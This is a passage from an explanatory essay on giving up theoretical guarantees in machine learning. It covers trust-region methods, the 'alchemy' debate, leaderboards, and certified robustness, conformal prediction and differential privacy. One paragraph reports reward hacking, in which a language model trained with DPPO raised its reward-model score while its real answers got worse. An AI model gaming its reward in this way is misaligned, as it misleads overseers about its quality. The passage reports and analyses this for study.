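The evidence for DPPO is experimental. In one test, the researchers trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already sometimes solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO nearly reached 100%, while methods without a trust region collapsed, even with a very small step size. The instability came from at most 0.5% of updates, those that cut a token's probability by more than 0.5 in a response with a negative advantage. Blocking only these updates stabilized training.

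In larger experiments on models with up to 30 billion weights, DPPO learned faster than GRPO and reached higher scores on the AIME mathematics competition. GRPO collapsed in one of the five settings. On AlpacaEval, where another language model judges open-ended answers, DPPO raised a model's length-adjusted win rate from 59.4% to 80.9%, while GRPO raised it to 77.1%.

### A penalty instead of clipping

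Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, address a different weakness, the flat objective beyond PPO's limits. Their method, CFPO, maximizes

r·A − |A|(r − 1)²/(2ε).

With ε = 0.2, this objective is highest when the ratio r is 1.2 if the advantage is positive, and 0.8 if it is negative. If the ratio goes beyond that point, the gradient pulls it back.

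In their tests on mathematics problems, GRPO became unstable when it reused each batch of responses about eight times, and in most settings it collapsed at 16. CFPO stayed stable for longer and matched GRPO's accuracy, though it learned more slowly at first. But it still relies on the sampled token's ratio, so it has the problem Qi and colleagues identified. It would keep a token with a probability of 0.0001 close to 0.00012, but when the advantage is negative, it would aim to lower a token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.80.

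The two proposals fix different parts of PPO. DPPO limits a better quantity but, like PPO, only stops pushing the policy further once it reaches the limit. CFPO pulls the policy back but measures the wrong quantity. New methods, including *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), still start from the 2015 bound, even though practical algorithms take steps far too large for the bound to guarantee improvement.

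### Higher reward and acceptable behaviour

Developers can partly replace the theorem's guarantee with measurement. They can score the model on held-out prompts after each stage of training and return to an earlier version if the score has fallen. This carries little risk when a bad update wastes only computing time. A robot learning in a workshop can do damage before anyone measures its new policy, so a guarantee made before the update would be much more valuable there.

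Even the full theorem would guarantee only that the expected reward does not fall. Like the generalization bounds, it covers only an average. If an update raises the reward by 0.02 on 99% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 1%, the average still rises by about 0.01. The prompts whose reward fell could be the ones on which the model used to refuse a dangerous request.

The reward being maximized may also differ from what people want, as with the clipped Atari rewards. In the AlpacaEval experiment, DPPO's score from the reward model rose from 51 at step 150 to 70 at step 450, but the later versions did worse on AlpacaEval. Qi and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without giving better answers, and they reported results from step 150. The later steps would still count as improvements under the theorem, so a separate test was needed to show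 that training had gone on too long.

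## Was it right to give up guarantees? The arguments

In the episodes so far, methods with weaker guarantees, or none, displaced methods with stronger ones because they got better results. Researchers have argued since at least 2007 over whether that was wise, and the argument became a public quarrel in December 2017. They often conflate whether giving up guarantees sped up progress in machine learning with whether people can still vouch for the resulting systems.

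### The case for the trade

Yann LeCun has been one of the most persistent defenders of trading guarantees for performance. A slide in his 2007 talk comparing SVMs with convolutional networks was titled "Theoretical Guarantees are overrated". He argued that if experiments show a method works and no theorem explains why, the theory is inadequate, and that if experiments and theory disagree, the theory is wrong. The second claim can't be literally true, because an experiment can't refute a theorem. It can only show that the theorem's conditions don't hold or that people have read too much into its conclusion. On the same slide, though, LeCun urged researchers to look for guarantees "aggressively" and to use theory to expand their creativity rather than restrict it.

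The full case, as LeCun and others have made it, rests on four claims:

1. Methods without proofs performed better.
2. A guarantee gives no protection when its conditions fail, and on real data they often do.
3. Researchers who insist on proofs end up working on easy problems.
4. Theory usually comes after a working device, so a lack of theory is no reason to hold a method back.

The results on photographs, Atari games and language support the first claim for those tasks. Lipton's essay for KDnuggets mentions the reasonable reply that the three most valuable algorithms in machine learning may still be linear regression, logistic regression and k-means clustering (which sorts data points into groups), all of which theorists understand well. Deep networks outperformed other methods where the inputs were raw and plentiful, like pixels or text, but much everyday data analysis doesn't have such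 inputs.

Richard Sutton, whose textbook named the deadly triad, offered a broader explanation in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge, because computation keeps getting cheaper. A program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. General methods also won in Go, 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton wrote that building in knowledge helps in the short term, but that progress then levels off.

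Sutton's argument is about hand-built knowledge, and he never mentions proofs. A method can make good use of extra computation and still have a guarantee. Alpha-beta search, the standard technique in chess programs, provably finds a move as good as it would by checking every line of play to the same depth, and a faster computer lets it look further ahead. The bitter lesson is a reason to give up a guarantee only where the provable method can't use the extra computation, as was the case with kernel SVMs on ImageNet.

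### The alchemy talk

At the 2017 NIPS conference, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier on speeding up kernel methods. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy, which also produced useful results that its practitioners couldn't explain. According to the Live Science article *Google AI Expert*, he thought alchemy might be good enough for a photo-sharing service, but that AI had become too important to society to rely on it.

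Part of the complaint was that when training fails, nobody can say why. One of the talk's examples was a training run that broke after a change in how the software rounded numbers. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) later conceded that the cause was a software bug, not a flaw in the algorithm. The new rounding had turned Adam's β₂ from 0.999 into 1, so the running average v stayed at its starting value of zero, and Adam divided by zero. The mistake rather helps their case, though, because two experts had blamed an unstable algorithm for a bug with much the same symptom.

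They stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led gradient descent to very different solutions. The order matters because computers round the result of each step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost to rounding, but subtracting first gives 1. On a strongly convex loss, rounding errors of that size would normally change the answer only slightly.

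Rahimi and Recht also pointed out that practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or Adam can train it. The networks that remain in use therefore suit those optimizers, and an optimizer that reduces the training error faster may do worse on test data. Adam's long record of success is thus partly due to people choosing networks that it can train.

LeCun replied within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison with alchemy insulting and wrong. He argued that understanding is good but so is inventing new methods, and that criticizing a successful community because theory had not caught up was like criticizing James Watt for not being Carnot. He told Rahimi to work on the theory "instead of suggesting that the Good Old NIPS world was a better place".

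By rigor, Rahimi and Recht meant mainly better experiments, of the controlled kind that physicists use to take apart a complex system. Rahimi had not asked for a return to provable methods. They objected to empirical work that had narrowed to beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", but they said they did not want innovation to slow down. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi also described the problem as one of teaching. Experienced people like LeCun had built up intuitions over many experiments, but newcomers saw whole models working as if by magic. He asked for "simple experiments, simple theorems" that would pass the intuitions on, and he agreed that alchemy speeds research up. The two sides agreed about more than their tone suggests, but they disagreed about whether "it worked" was a good enough justification.

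### Gains from tuning

The first claim in favour of the trade depends on fair comparisons, and many comparisons were unfair. Lipton and Steinhardt collected examples in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. In 2018 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom found that a series of improvements in language modelling, which researchers had credited to new network designs, came from better tuning of settings such as the step size. When they tuned every design with equal care, a type of network that had hardly changed since 1997 performed best. The comparison of PPO with TRPO in the previous section had a similar outcome.

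A high score on a test can also mean less than the test's name suggests. In 2016, Danqi Chen and colleagues found that in a popular test of "reading comprehension", one sentence of the passage was enough to answer 73% of the questions, and only 2% needed several sentences. Simple models beat the elaborate ones that others had designed for the task.

The usual remedy is an *ablation study*, which removes the parts of a method one at a time to see which matter. Rahimi and colleagues recommended such studies in a follow-up to the alchemy talk. An ablation study requires no theorem, which supports Rahimi's view that the field could have had much more rigor without giving up any performance.

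Lipton and Steinhardt were equally critical of theory that exists for show. Early in Lipton's doctoral studies, an experienced colleague told him that a paper needed more equations because reviewers take them as a sign of depth. The pair's best-known example of a theorem with little bearing on its paper is the convergence theorem for convex problems in the Adam paper, which is false. These examples suggest that a demand for proofs can lead researchers to add them for show as easily as for understanding.

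### Did the lack of proofs keep neural networks out?

LeCun also wrote in his reply that the attitude behind the talk had once led researchers to abandon neural networks "for over 10 years", despite ample evidence that they worked. He said researchers did this because the networks' nonconvex losses came with no guarantee of convergence.

This argument has some support. In 2000, mentioning neural networks in a paper's title was correlated with rejection at NIPS, and LeCun's striking results on cluttered images in 2007 did not bring the field back to them. But *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024), which draws on 45 interviews with researchers, funders and executives, gives a more mixed account. Networks were slow to train on the processors of the time, and custom chips cost too much. Even the missing guarantee was partly a practical problem. Backpropagation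 could settle on a poor solution, so people had to adjust the settings and try several times, which they didn't have to do with a convex method.

The networks' return is better evidence. According to Koch and Peterson, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 had nearly the same design as one that LeCun built in 1989. It had grown from three hidden layers to eight and from about 10,000 weights to 60 million, which graphics processors and a dataset of over a million labelled images had made feasible. Nobody had proved a new theorem, so if the lack of proofs had been the main obstacle, it would still have held neural networks back in 2013. Instead, publications on them took off that year.

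Researchers seem to have used proofs to choose between methods that performed equally well. SVMs and convolutional networks did equally well on handwritten digits, so theory and ease of training could decide the choice. Those considerations mattered little when networks had the lead on ImageNet. LeCun is probably right that some researchers ignored good evidence, but data and computation explain more of the timing of the shift to neural networks.

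A related charge is that insisting on proofs leads people to easy problems. In his best-known line, LeCun compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist's post on the blog Windows on Theory, accepts the charge where the aim is practical, but argues that if the aim is to understand the terrain, it makes sense to start where the light is and work outwards.

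The theory in earlier sections had mixed success in extending beyond simple cases. The proofs for very wide networks mostly remained limited to the tractable case they started from, while bounds based on description length progressed from handwritten digits to language models in seven years.

### Steam engines and boilers

LeCun cited the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as cases where practice came before theory. The steam engine fits well, because Watt patented his improvements in 1769 and Sadi Carnot did not publish the founding work of thermodynamics until 1824.

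For the other examples, much depends on which theory one counts. Radio preceded information theory, as LeCun says, but it followed Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, which implied the existence of radio waves some twenty years before anyone produced them. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before electronic computers existed. The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift when they flew in 1903, but they had measured some 200 wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel in 1901, which is the kind of simple experiment Rahimi was asking for.

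LeCun's reply also leaves out boiler accidents. In the United States, exploding steamboat boilers killed more than two thousand people in the first half of the nineteenth century. Congress passed a weak safety law in 1838 and a stricter one in 1852, which had inspectors test boilers under pressure and license the engineers who ran them. Thermodynamics contributed little to these measures, because Carnot's theory is about how much work an engine can get out of heat, not whether its boiler will burst.

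Something similar happened in aviation a century later. In 1954 two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight, although aerodynamics was by then a mature science. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue.

The precedents therefore support LeCun on progress, since Watt built his steam engine without Carnot's theory. They are less reassuring about safety, because neither the engine nor the later theory made boilers safe. That took separate testing and inspection, which mostly began after boilers had killed people.

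### Breiman's two cultures

The statistician Leo Breiman, who had spent thirteen years as a consultant, argued forcefully for the remaining claim, that a guarantee gives no protection when its conditions fail. *Statistical Modeling* (Breiman, 2001) divides people who analyse data into two cultures. The data-modelling culture, which Breiman put at 98% of statisticians, assumes that a particular random process, such as a linear formula plus noise, produced the data, and derives tests and confidence intervals from that assumption. The algorithmic culture treats the process as unknown and judges a method by its accuracy on data held back for testing.

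Breiman objected that the first culture's conclusions describe the assumed model and not nature. In one example, a statistician looked for sex discrimination in a university's salaries by fitting a linear formula to 25 measures of academic performance, plus gender. The coefficient for gender was significant at the 5% level, which people took as strong evidence of discrimination. The 5% level is a kind of guarantee that, if the linear formula is right and gender makes no difference, a result at least this extreme will turn up at most one time in twenty. But nobody had shown that the formula was right, and the usual checks might not have revealed that it was wrong. In a simulation with seven variables, Breiman found that these checks accepted a linear formula until the data were extremely nonlinear. A guarantee whose conditions fail can be worse than none if people go on trusting it. In this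 case, discrimination may well have existed, but the 5% figure was much weaker evidence of it than people thought.

Breiman's own consulting gives two examples of the alternative. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he tried to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles twelve hours ahead, using more than 450 weather variables. He fitted a formula to five years of data, and testing it on the next two years showed that it gave too many false alarms. The project failed. In another project, he trained a decision tree to recognize chemicals that contain chlorine, and it was right 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. He described the method to a prominent statistician, whose first question was "What's the model for the data?"

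These arguments favour testing over unchecked assumptions, but a method without a theorem still works only under certain conditions, which nobody has written down. Users of the perceptron theorem at least know to check whether a line separates the data. Breiman's test set had a condition too, since accurate predictions over two years would have been little evidence of how well the method would predict ozone after a change in traffic or fuel.

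### How leaderboards replaced proofs

Without proofs, the field needed another way to decide whose work was good. Koch and Peterson trace the method it adopted to DARPA, the US defence research agency. Until the 1980s, DARPA gave large grants to a few AI laboratories and asked for little in return. Its managers often lacked the expertise to assess the work, and judged it partly by how nervous the researcher presenting it looked.

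In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager with a small budget for speech recognition, proposed a contest. DARPA would set the task and the measure of success. The teams would run their programs on recordings they had not seen, the most accurate program would win the grant, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first round, in 1987, a statistical model narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules. Five more teams joined the next year, and the statistical model won easily. (Sutton puts the same victory in a DARPA competition of the 1970s.)

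Like a proof, a contest of this kind lets a stranger accept a claim without trusting the person who makes it. A contest is much quicker than a proof, and it can settle a dispute between methods that have no theory in common. But its result covers only one dataset, while a proof covers every case that meets its conditions. The statistician David Donoho later credited such contests with much of machine learning's success.

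The practice spread to handwriting, photographs and text. Koch and Peterson report that major conferences eventually required a record score for acceptance instead of theoretical novelty, though a record score was not always enough. Papers had often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, which shows how much data a method needs, but tables of accuracy alone replaced most of these plots.

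Koch and Peterson call the result a monoculture. In about 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018, work on neural networks rose sharply after 2012 while work on rival methods stayed level. They think leaderboards contributed, because the safest way to set a record is to make a small change to the current leader. A scientist at Apple told them that intellectual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but with more data and computation "at least you are guaranteed". That guarantee is a trend rather than a theorem, but it evidently guided research as the theorems once had. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, a later paper on the same history, adds that the opacity of deep networks made them harder to judge in other ways, which increased reliance on scores.

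The paper counts aren't enough to tell how much of this was due to leaderboards, since they would look the same if deep networks were simply better. But choosing the dataset clearly gives power over what counts as better, and few institutions have that power. According to an interview on AIhub, roughly 400 institutions had created datasets, and the datasets from about 12 of them accounted for at least half of all use.

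### Progress and assurance

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The statisticians' rule was to keep test data locked away, but machine-learning researchers put the data online and reused them for years. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10 alone. Reusing test data this way violated a condition of Hoeffding's inequality, the field's simplest remaining guarantee.

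This did surprisingly little harm to the choice between models. A model that ranks higher on ImageNet usually ranks higher elsewhere. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy figures don't carry over in this way, as Recht's rebuilt test sets had shown. Suppose that models A and B have error rates of 10% and 15% on a benchmark, and 20% and 25% in a hospital. A developer who used the benchmark to choose A would have picked the better model for the hospital, but its error rate there would be twice the benchmark figure.

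So the trade looks good for progress, at least in the form it took until about 2020. But nobody can compare the actual field with one that kept the same methods and ran better experiments. Lipton and Steinhardt think better scholarship would speed research up. If they are right, the field gained nothing from some of what it gave up.

Since then even rankings have become less dependable. Language models train on so much of the internet that outsiders can't tell how closely the training data resembled a test. Hardt suggests fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that none has an advantage in preparation. Combining many tasks into one ranking can also make the order of two models depend on which other models are included. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's place over five tasks, and A beats B on three of them and loses on two. A leads, with an average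 place of 1.4 to B's 1.6. If a weaker model is added that comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two, A's average becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B leads although neither model has changed.

Commercial pressure makes this worse. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concludes that the benchmarks developers highlight serve more as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing than as measurements. Many of these benchmarks are presented as tests of knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly test science and mathematics.

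In some uses, there are no known correct answers to check a model's predictions against. *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (Thomas, 2025) describes a model that learned from 22 million enzymes and then predicted the unknown functions of 450 others. The work appeared in a prestigious journal and attracted 22,000 views. Its results were full of errors, and finding them took the kind of painstaking work that brings little reward.

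In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that performance testing has taken the place of understanding in AI. Testing suits the pursuit of capability, in Nguyen's view, because developers can measure what a system does and train it to do more. *Alignment*, making a system's goals match those of its designers or of humanity, also concerns what the system must never do, including in situations unlike its training. For that, Nguyen argues, people need to understand the system well enough to foresee how it could go wrong.

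Medicine, which Nguyen himself mentions, is a partial counterexample, since doctors get reliable results from treatments they only partly understand. But the results of a clinical trial carry over when later patients resemble those in the trial, and an AI system with wide freedom to act will meet situations that no test included. Ruling out rare failures also takes many tests.

The guarantees the field gave up mostly concerned averages, so they would not have covered such failures either. In practice, giving them up mattered more because it made mistakes harder to diagnose. If two teams minimize the same strongly convex loss and get different results, at least one has made a mistake, but two runs of a deep network can differ just because they started from different random weights.

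## Guarantees added to trained networks

Some researchers take deep networks as they are and try to prove one narrow property of them. They have had some success with three. A network is *robust* at an input if changing that input by less than a stated amount never alters the network's answer. A prediction method has *coverage* if the set of answers it returns contains the right one with at least a stated probability. Training is *private* if no single example has much influence on the resulting model. None of the proofs requires a convex loss or an explanation of why the network works.

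### Exact verification of small networks

An attacker can often change an image too slightly for a person to notice and still make a network mislabel it. Many defences were supported only by experiments, and stronger attacks later broke them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter recount in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A proof would cover every attack up to a given size, including ones nobody has thought of. It needs a *specification*, a formal statement of what a system must or must not do. Here the specification is that every input within distance r of x gets the same label as x.

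*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) studied ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system consists of 45 networks with 300 ReLU units each. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft and a nearby intruder, and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict". One specification required a network to advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is far enough away. This specification covers a whole region of inputs, not just those near a single input.

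To prove a specification, Reluplex searches for a counterexample. If we knew which ReLU units were active (passing on their sum) and which were inactive (outputting zero), the network would be linear, and linear programming could find a counterexample or show that none exists. But 300 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even for simple properties, so any method will probably be too slow on some networks.

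Reluplex delays choosing whether each ReLU unit is active or inactive. It first solves the linear constraints while ignoring the ReLU rule, then repairs the units that break the rule. It splits a unit into the two cases only when repairs fail, and many units never need to be split. Earlier specialized tools could handle only 10 to 20 hidden units.

### Bound propagation and branch and bound

The best current verifiers calculate limits on each unit's output, layer by layer. Suppose a network computes |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that its output stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. Each hidden unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the calculation shows only that the sum is at most 2, which doesn't prove the claim. It ignores the fact that the two units can't both output 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that methods of this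 kind can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating in this way, but says they work well in practice.

Limits that depend on x are tighter. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these limits cancels the x, so the output is at most 1, which proves the property.

In a deep network, the limits are usually still somewhat loose. The verifier then picks a unit that could be either active or inactive, splits the problem into those two cases, and calculates tighter limits for each. It repeats this until it has proved every case or found a counterexample. This method, called *branch and bound*, still takes exponential time in the worst case.

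Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions in the ACAS Xu benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The original attempts on some of these took days or never finished. The specification held in 139 cases, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that violated it. A simple entry that calculated bounds without splitting proved only 54 of the 139.

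The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, which allowed changes to anything from one pixel to the whole image. It did less well on transformers, proving 123 of 200 properties on two networks with at most 76,000 weights each. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but the benchmark contains few images with known attacks, so it would rarely expose a tool that wrongly reported robustness. ACT gave ten incorrect results on other benchmarks.

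This is a general problem. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but accepting that none exists requires trusting the verifier. Two researchers built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it had no incorrect results in the main track. The organizers' long-term goal is to require a *certificate* with each answer that a property holds. A certificate is a mathematical object that takes little computation to check and whose existence proves the property.

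### Randomized smoothing

Branch and bound has to track individual units, which limits the size of the networks it can handle. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it uses only the network's answers. It makes many copies of an image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, and runs the network on each copy. The *smoothed classifier* returns the most common label.

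Suppose the network labels a noisy copy of x "cat" with probability at least p, where p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier answers "cat" for every image within a distance

r = σΦ⁻¹(p)

of x. Distance here is the square root of the sum of squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, in standard deviations above the mean, below which a normal random number falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so r is about 1.16.

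The proof calculates the worst that any network could do. If an attacker moves the image, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Among all networks that label 99% of the original cloud "cat", the one that loses the most "cat" labels has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. That boundary must be 1.16 from x to leave 99% of the original cloud on the "cat" side. If the attacker moves the image by 1, the boundary is still 0.16 away, and about 63% of the cloud is on the "cat" side. The share falls to half only when the image has moved by 1.16.

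The theorem assumes nothing about the network, but p has to be estimated. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph and left at most a 0.1% chance of a wrong radius. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can certify a radius of at most about 3.8σ. More noise raises this limit but makes photographs harder to recognize. Newer versions first remove the noise with a diffusion model, the kind that generates images, so that an existing classifier can label the copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that errors in the denoiser's noise estimates lower accuracy, and improved the results by training the classifier to tolerate these errors.

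### Certified and ordinary accuracy

One can also build robustness into the network. A function has *Lipschitz constant* K if moving its input by a distance d changes its output by at most Kd. If K = 1 and a two-class network's score is 0.6 above the threshold, no change to the input smaller than 0.6 can alter the label. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, but in an ordinary network that product is usually too large to be useful. For ten layers with a constant of 2 each, it is 1,024. Designers therefore use layers that preserve distances, as rotations do. A single run of the network is then enough to compute the radius within which the label cannot change, as Brau, Piras and colleagues explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on ten years of such designs. In *LipNeXt* (2026), Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained networks of this kind with up to two billion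 weights.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly and for which there is a proof that no allowed change to the image would alter the label. In the table, "±2/255" means that every colour value may change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, and "distance" is the measure used for smoothing.

| Images and allowed change | Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
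|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ±2/255 | α,β-CROWN | 85.4% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ±8/255 | α,β-CROWN | 57.7% | 34.6% |
| CIFAR-10, distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet, distance 36/255 | LipNeXt | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, distance 1 | LipNeXt | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, distance 1 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Even the ordinary accuracies are lower than they could be, because these networks were all designed or trained for certification. For example, the smoothed classifier in the last row uses a standard design that gets about 76% on ImageNet without noise. The certified changes are also small. A distance of 36/255, spread evenly over the 150,528 colour values of a typical ImageNet input, changes each value by about a tenth of one brightness level.

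Some of the gap between the two columns comes from the limits of the verifier. In the first row, α,β-CROWN left 14.3% of the cases undecided after 1,000 seconds each, so the share of images on which the network is both right and robust could be as high as 74.6%. At a distance of 1, smoothing certified more ImageNet images in 2019 than LipNeXt did in 2026, but LipNeXt's proofs are not subject to sampling error and take a fraction of a second.

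### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction deals with uncertainty by returning a set of answers that contains the right one with probability at least 1 − α, where the user chooses α. According to *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (2024), the method works with any model and needs only some labelled examples not used in training.

Suppose an image classifier gives each possible label a probability, and we want 80% coverage, so α = 0.2.

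1. Run the classifier on nine labelled images and score each by 1 minus the probability it gave the right label. Suppose the scores, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.90.
2. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − α and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so take the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most 0.60, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.40.

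If the classifier gives a new image 55% for "cat", 42% for "dog" and 3% for "fox", the set is {cat, dog}. If it gives "cat" 97%, the set is {cat}.

The guarantee holds because, if the new image comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. The set misses the right label only if that score ranks ninth or tenth, which happens 20% of the time. The proof requires only that the examples be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This condition is slightly weaker than the i.i.d. assumption.

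The guarantee holds however poor the classifier is, but a poor classifier reaches 80% coverage by returning long lists of labels. The lists also get long when the user wants high coverage and has little data. With nine examples and a target of 95%, step 2 calls for the tenth smallest of nine scores. No such score exists, so the method has to return every label, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information. Avoiding this at 95% coverage takes at least 19 examples.

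The 80% is an average over possible calibration sets, as *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. With nine examples, the true coverage with a particular set typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points, and with 999 examples by about 1.3. The 80% is also an average over cases. If one patient in ten has a rare form of a disease, a diagnostic tool with 90% coverage could cover 95% of the common cases and only 45% of the rare ones. According to *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023), no conformal method can in general guarantee exact coverage for each particular input.

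Even the average coverage guarantee fails when the data shift. If the classifier moves to a hospital with an older scanner and half of the new scores exceed 0.60, coverage there is 50%, and users can't tell from the output. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) proves a weaker guarantee for data that are not exchangeable. The guaranteed coverage is 1 − α minus three error terms that reflect how well the calibration data represent the new cases. Using this guarantee requires upper bounds on those terms, which nobody has after an unexpected change.

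The method uses only a model's outputs, so it can be applied to models of any size. *Data-Driven Calibration of Prediction Sets in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) applies it to large models that answer questions about images. Building the set is difficult for tasks such as essay writing, because a program can't list every acceptable essay the way it can list the answers to a multiple-choice question.

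### Differential privacy

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including personal details. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one example can affect the result of training. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible results,

P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(result from D′ is in S) + δ.

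With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4. If a model trained without your letter has a one-in-a-million chance of producing your phone number, adding the letter can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million, plus δ. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, later processing that doesn't use the data again can't weaken the guarantee. A company can therefore fine-tune the model on other data, or publish its weights, without losing the guarantee.

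The standard method is *DP-SGD*, which modifies stochastic gradient descent. It clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C, then adds normally distributed noise, in proportion to C, to the sum of the gradients. Clipping limits how much one example can contribute, and the noise hides the contribution that remains. The proof assumes a strong adversary, described in *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026), who knows two datasets and all the settings, sees the update, and has to tell which dataset produced it.

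The largest open language model trained this way from the start is Google's VaultGemma, with one billion weights. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google Research's announcement, also titled *VaultGemma*, says the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches. In the published settings, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.614C, so its total length over a billion weights is about 19,400C. Clipping limits each sequence's gradient to length C, so the gradients of 1,000 sequences add up to at most 1,000C, far less than the noise. VaultGemma used batches of about 518,000 sequences, whose gradients can add up to 518,000C if they all point the same way.

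Over 100,000 updates, this comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per weight, compared with the 20 or so that are most efficient in ordinary training (though developers of small models often use many more). In spite of the effort, VaultGemma performs roughly like GPT-2, a model from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
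| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy may not account for the whole gap, since VaultGemma used Gemma 2's older data and training recipe. But the large deficit in trivia is to be expected, because DP-SGD limits how well a model can learn details that appear in only a few documents, whether they are private or just obscure. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) scored the factual accuracy of texts the models wrote. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%.

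Google also measured the benefit by giving VaultGemma 50-token openings from about a million training texts and checking whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens. Google found no memorized text in VaultGemma, but some in every earlier Gemma model.

The guarantee applies to individual sequences, not to people or facts. Some documents appear in the training data up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. The general rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of copies, so seven copies give ε = 14 and a factor of 1.2 million. A bound that loose is almost meaningless, and a secret repeated on many web pages has no useful protection.

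VaultGemma was still the leading example in June 2026, when Sinha (2026), in *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, cited it as proof that the method works at production scale. But DeepSeek-V3 has 671 times as many weights as VaultGemma. Sinha was writing about privately fine-tuning an existing model on a company's own data, which costs much less than private training from scratch. The VaultGemma report warns, however, that private fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected and can create a false sense of security.

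### Which properties of advanced AI have this form?

These guarantees still hold for deep networks because they depend on few assumptions about the network. DP-SGD limits each example's influence regardless of what the network learns from it, and smoothing and conformal prediction use only the network's outputs. α,β-CROWN uses every weight, but it doesn't require anyone to understand what each weight does.

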